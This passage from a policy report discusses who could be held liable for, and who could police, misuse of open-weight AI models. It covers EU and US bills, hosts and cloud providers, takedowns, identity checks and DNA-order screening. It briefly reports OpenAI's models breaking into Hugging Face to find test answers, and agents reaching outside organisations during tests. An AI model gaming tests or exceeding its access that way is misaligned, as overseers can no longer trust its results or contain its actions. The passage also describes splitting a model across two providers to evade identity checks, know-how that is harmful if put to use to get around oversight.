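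Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. A modification can count as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, even if it took little computing. This test covers tampering better than the one in the AI Act's guidelines, which is based on how much computing the modifier used. Gomes therefore treats the companies that deploy modified models as the main bearers of product liability, but points out that liability doesn't address non-commercial misuse. Someone who posts a tampered model anonymously and for free is hard to find, and the directive covers only commercial activity.

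The directive also gives developers a reason to correct their models. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, but not for a user's failure to install one. An open-weight developer can therefore partly protect itself by publishing a corrected version, even though it can't replace the old copies.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament want new liability rules after AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the AI Act is sufficient.

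### Proposals in the United States

American politicians of both parties have moved towards liability since the summer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Trump administration's support for using liability to enforce AI safety. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages.

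On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. Almost all victims of a misused open-weight model would be third parties, because they would have no contract with the developer.

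The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act has a similar rule. According to Hashim and colleagues, the December draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the act would also impose civil penalties for violations, which a company would pay to the government even if nobody had been hurt.

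These proposals suit accidents better than deliberate misuse. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, nobody had told them to, so the action was unintended. But if an open-weight model attacks a hospital on a criminal's orders, it does what its user intended. SAFE's liability rule might not apply to such an attack, the kind of misuse that most worries critics of open weights, unless the final text treats it as unintended by the developer.

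Congress would also have to decide who counts as the developer of an agent. Z.ai might train a model that a second company fine-tunes and a third connects to customers' e-mail. If the agent deletes a stranger's files, any of the three could be at fault. The third company could have restricted what the agent was allowed to do, so it will often be the right one to sue. Making the original developer pay for every such accident would give the other two less reason to be careful.

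### Whether liability would make releases safer

The best argument for liability is that it can influence the decision to publish, which nobody can reverse later. A company that expects to pay for harm must weigh that harm before publishing, even if no regulator has thought of the particular danger. A second state bill, drafted by the Future of Life Institute, would impose strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute argues that this would give developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. The bill would also give victims six years to sue after discovering their injury and ban contracts that shift a developer's liability to others.

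Liability can also add force to other duties. Ignoring a safety framework is riskier for a company if lawyers can later use the framework in court as evidence of what the company knew. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) thinks that adding liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, to one frontier developer's policy blueprint would create consequences for breaching the blueprint's other obligations. But it calls liability the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

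The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a company that couldn't pay the full damages. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a developer that had to cover all the damage would have reason to spend up to that amount to prevent it. A company with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $50,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap if insurers were willing to cover a risk they cannot yet estimate.

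The gap in liability is even larger for foreign developers. An American patient might win a case against Moonshot but find no assets in the United States to collect. Since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, a strict American rule would mainly burden the American companies trying to offer an alternative.

Liability could also discourage useful releases. A company that publishes weights gives much of their value to other people, who keep the savings and profits. If the company must also pay for the harm the weights cause, it has a reason to keep a model on its own servers even when releasing it would do far more good than harm. This problem is worse under strict liability than under a negligence rule, which lets a developer defend itself by showing that it tested carefully.

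The Manhattan Institute proposes to encourage open releases by offering American AI companies the safe harbour from antitrust law that they want. It would let them cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models without facing claims that they are restricting competition. In return, companies that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation would take place while the developer could still withhold the model, and the schedule would let businesses plan around the releases.

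This safe harbour would not protect a developer from a patient's claim for damages, so Congress could combine it with liability. The safe harbour would offer little to a university or a small company that has no need to coordinate with competitors, and nothing to a laboratory in Beijing.

A legislature could make a similar bargain over liability. Courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had tested a tampered copy of its model, submitted to outside evaluation and corrected known flaws. Victims could overturn the presumption by showing that the company had hidden a bad result or ignored an obvious danger. Careful developers could then estimate their risk, and they would have more reason to be careful than under a complete exemption. This would work only if the required tests were demanding, because otherwise companies would do the minimum needed to win in court.

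## Which duties can fall on those who host, run or possess the models?

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't see who is running the model, but other businesses often can. Most people download weights from a few websites, and anyone who wants to use the largest models usually has to rent computers or buy answers from a company that runs them. A legislature can give these businesses duties that the developer can no longer perform.

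### Who can see misuse, and who can stop it

A host may be a repository, such as Hugging Face or Alibaba's ModelScope, which stores model files for download, or an inference company, such as Fireworks or Together AI, which runs models and sells their output. Cloud providers rent out chips and may not know what their customers run on them.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Examples of law that already applies |
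|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts, download counts | Further downloads from its own site | EU Digital Services Act; US criminal law, though US sites are shielded from many civil suits over users' uploads |
| Inference companies | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | A request, a customer, or all use of a model on its service | Sanctions; China's rules for public AI services |
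| Cloud providers | Who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long; usually not the prompts | The rental | Sanctions |
| Modifiers | Their own training data and test results | Publication of their altered version | EU product liability if they sell it; criminal law on illegal tools |
| End users | What they ask and what they do with the answer | Their own use | Ordinary criminal and civil law |

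Inference companies have nearly as much control over an open model on their own service as OpenAI has over a closed one. Some are so large that a filter at one company covers a great many users. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's paid interface for programmers had handled at the end of March.

Some services are only intermediaries. OpenRouter carried 119.1 trillion tokens for Chinese models in one week of November, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper 人民日报. OpenRouter generally passes requests to other companies, which may see OpenRouter's account and not the customer's. A duty to check customers should therefore fall on whichever business deals with them directly.

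### How much hardware a model needs

Inference companies and cloud providers matter because the largest models are so big. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the same memory figures.

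The Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3's hardware needs are a good guide to K3.1 Pro's. K3's download is about 1.56 terabytes, a little larger than the calculation suggests, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than eleven. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so two servers would hold the model and leave about 700 gigabytes for the text it is processing.

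Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, enough for a company to serve many customers at a good speed. According to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), the hardware would cost over 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw almost 45 kilowatts.

Renting chips is far cheaper than buying them. At $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost $48 an hour and 64 cost $192. A criminal group could afford that, but it would have to rent from a business that can ask who it is and cut off its access.

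A home computer could get round this, slowly, by keeping the model on a fast drive and reading the necessary weights for each token. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its weights per token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. At 7 gigabytes a second, reading them would take about seven seconds per token, or two hours for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would help somewhat. Nobody could attack a network at that speed, but someone who wanted a single answer about a virus might be willing to wait.

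A small model needs none of this. One with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Tetra* (2026), a compression method, shrinks a model of that size to 2.76 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Once the user has downloaded it, no host or cloud provider sees how it is used.

### How long the size barrier will last

Compression only partly lowers the barrier. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of a large Korean model needed about 57 percent of the memory of the 8-bit version and kept 99 percent of its average score on eleven tasks. But the 1.4 terabytes given for Kimi is already its size at 4 bits. Even at the 2.7 bits reported in *Tetra*, Kimi's weights would take up about 945 gigabytes.

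The bigger threat is that small models will gain abilities that only large ones have now. 爱范儿 reports that most people who ran DeepSeek's R1 at home in 2025 used distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, not the full 671-billion-weight model. Moonshot has not published a similar family of small versions for K3, but others can try to make them.

Most downloads are already of small models. According to a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, summarised in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83 percent of all downloads to date where the size was known, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 percent. Duties on inference companies and cloud providers therefore miss most private use of open models, but they cover much of the use of the most capable ones. That trade is reasonable only until a laptop can run a model with the same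 dangerous abilities as the large ones.

Size also limits who can alter a model. Tse and colleagues divide possible misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. A skilled developer can fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on a single machine but would need to rent hardware to fine-tune Kimi.

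### Removing models made for crime

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires sites that store users' files to let people report illegal material and to tell uploaders why it was removed. A site that knows about an illegal file and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. The Act bars governments from making sites monitor everything their users upload.

Hugging Face bans illegal material and sexual content that involves children or was made without the consent of the person shown. Users can report a model, and staff can restrict or remove it. Developers can also "gate" a model so that users must log in and share contact details before downloading it. Automated scans check files for malicious code, which protects the person downloading a model but not the people it might be used against. ModelScope must follow Chinese rules on illegal content. It should also know who uploaded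 a file, because China's Cybersecurity Law requires publishing services to verify their users' identities.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, offers some evidence of what removal achieves. In 2025, Oxford researchers counted nearly 35,000 models for making fake images of particular real people, almost all of them women. People had downloaded these models about 15 million times. Civitai banned models of real people that May, under pressure from payment companies. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find, but nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer fake images.

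Repositories can't test every file. Hugging Face now holds over three million public models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). But 腾讯科技 reports that 1.5 percent of them, about 44,000 models in July, account for 99.2 percent of downloads, which is a more manageable number to check first. A popular model isn't necessarily dangerous, though, and a criminal needs only one copy of an obscure model.

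A law also has to define which models a site must remove. A model trained on abuse images, or advertised for stealing bank passwords, has a clearly unlawful purpose. But repositories also hold thousands of "uncensored" models that refuse less than the originals. Safety researchers use these to test what an attacker could do, and novelists use them to write scenes that other models won't. A duty to remove all uncensored models would prevent much lawful use, and criminals could recreate one for a few hundred dollars.

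### Checking customers and reporting abuse

Tse and colleagues conclude that identity checks and monitoring have to move from the developer to distribution platforms and the businesses that run the models. Stout, who opposes bans on open models, makes a similar argument on economic grounds. He argues that companies providing access are often the "least-cost avoiders", able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, because they can see payments, suspicious connections and patterns of requests. His argument is mainly about closed models and the companies that distil them, but an inference company running Kimi can see the same information.

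In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The proposed reporting duty would have missed most tampering, which takes far less computing than training a large model.

A better trigger for identity checks would be renting enough hardware to run a frontier model. For Kimi, that might mean 16 or more connected high-end chips at once. A student renting a single chip would be exempt. An attacker could avoid the check by renting eight chips from each of two providers and running half of the model's layers on each set. Little data passes between the two halves for each token, so an ordinary internet connection could carry it, though answers would come more slowly. A lower threshold would make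 this harder but would cover more people. Most customers above any such threshold have harmless purposes, so providers should be required to identify them but not to refuse them service. Regulators would also have to lower the threshold as capable models got smaller, until the checks covered too many people to be worthwhile.

Identity checks can fail, as Anthropic found when laboratories used fraudulent accounts to distil its models. An inference company can also filter requests and close accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters. A regulator could test the filters by posing as a customer. Moonshot already has a tool for testing whether other companies run its models accurately, so outside testing of this kind is practical.

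Developers can help by using their licences to impose conditions on large hosts. According to 快刀青衣, K3's licence sets extra terms for companies above a certain size that sell access to the model. Moonshot could use such terms to require filters. The terms may be hard to enforce in court, but according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), private companies are likely to follow them because ignoring them is legally risky.

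Some reporting duties already exist. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Legislators could extend these duties to cover serious attempts at hacking or weapons development. The developer has no logs of its own, so inference companies could also send it a summary of such attempts with customers' details removed.

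### Keeping warnings with altered models

When someone fine-tunes a model and uploads the result, the original developer's warnings may disappear, as licence restrictions often do. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网科技, so no developer could track them all.

A repository could require every uploader to name the parent model and automatically display the parent's warnings. Hugging Face already has a field for the parent, but uploaders can leave it blank. If an uploader names the wrong parent, a statistical fingerprint can often reveal the mismatch.

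The warning would have to state which version the developer tested. Otherwise, a hospital might see a good safety score for the original model and assume it applied to a copy that refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes measures for both developers and platforms, but says these can't eliminate misuse. Better labels would mostly protect honest users, and would cost very little.

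### What these duties could cost

The most serious drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy. Many customers choose open models to keep their data to themselves, and some inference companies promise not to store prompts. A law requiring these companies to record everything would create a large collection of medical questions, legal drafts and company secrets for thieves to steal. Companies can instead use automated filters to check requests and store only those that look dangerous, though some of these will still come from doctors, novelists and security researchers. Cloud providers should have even less access, because they rent out machines and can check a customer's identity without reading what is on them.

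Compliance would burden small hosts more than large ones. If it costs $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $2 million but 0.02% for one earning $1 billion. The Digital Services Act exempts small companies from many of its duties for platforms, though not from the basic duty to accept reports of illegal material. A similar exemption would suit a university that shares its own models. It would be less suitable for an inference company that runs frontier models, because a small business can rent chips to a dangerous customer as easily as a large business can.

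Gomes warns that restrictions push people towards services nobody supervises. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let anyone run compressed models on a home computer, where cloud providers can't see them. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These employees were avoiding office rules, so the survey doesn't show how criminals would respond to identity checks. Gomes expects more people to stay with supervised services if those services are affordable, which is a good reason to keep checks light for ordinary customers. Someone determined to avoid the checks could still use a foreign host until other countries adopted similar rules.

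A host that faces fines for leaving a bad model up but no penalty for taking a lawful one down will remove too many models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. The company initially concealed details of the request, but after news outlets reported on a draft of the paper, it disclosed some of them and said the rights holder had asked for the removal. Staff justified the decision by citing the underlying project's licence. The licence may have allowed the removal, but a general clause against harmful use can also serve as a pretext for removing political satire. Any duty to remove models should therefore require hosts to publish their reasons and offer a right of appeal.

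### Making possession or use a crime

A legislature can also punish what people do with a model instead of regulating the model itself. In February 2025, the UK government introduced its Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence aimed at AI tools for producing child sexual abuse images. The offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a tool "made or adapted" for that purpose, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The bill appears to have become law in 2026, though parts of such an act often take effect on different dates.

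This offence can still be enforced after a model is freely published, because each person who has such a tool can comply by deleting it. The police don't need to find every copy or prove who made the original model. If they seize a computer with a model adapted to generate abuse images, they can prosecute the owner even if they find no such images.

The offence does not cover a general image model that nobody has adapted, although a determined user might get illegal images from it. Making those images was already a crime in the UK. The police can't find a tool on a private computer until something else leads them to it, so many offenders will escape detection. A ban on possession can also obstruct safety testing. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to let approved testers check whether models could produce abuse images.

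This approach is harder to extend to hacking, because security professionals need many of the same tools as criminals. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, guilt therefore depends on the person's state of mind. It is a crime to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used for hacking offences, or to obtain one intending to commit them. Someone who fine-tuned an open model to break into banks and sold it to thieves could be breaking this law, while the investigators who used GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face would not be. Prosecutors would have to prove what the defendant believed or intended, which is difficult when the model also has honest customers.

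### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack still needs physical materials, such as custom DNA, which laboratories often order from manufacturers. A manufacturer can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and ask customers who place suspicious orders to prove that their work is legitimate. It doesn't need to know whether the customer used an open-weight model such as Kimi, a hosted model or a textbook, so a duty to screen orders works as well after a model's weights are published as before.

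Governments have mostly relied on voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders. Britain issued guidance in 2024. A US framework from the same year required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but this condition doesn't cover buyers who spend their own money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

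Voluntary screening has had serious gaps. In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work.

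A binding law could require regular tests of DNA suppliers with disguised orders, and penalties for those that fail. It would also have to cover benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules so that buyers could not order from abroad. Even then, the law would not stop someone from extracting a poison from a plant.

Hacking has no such supplier to regulate, because an attacker needs only a computer and a target. The closest equivalent is a duty on the makers of the software under attack. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to fix security flaws and supply updates, though most of its duties apply only from December 2027. These updates protect a hospital against a flaw whether the attacker found it with a published model, a hosted model or no model.
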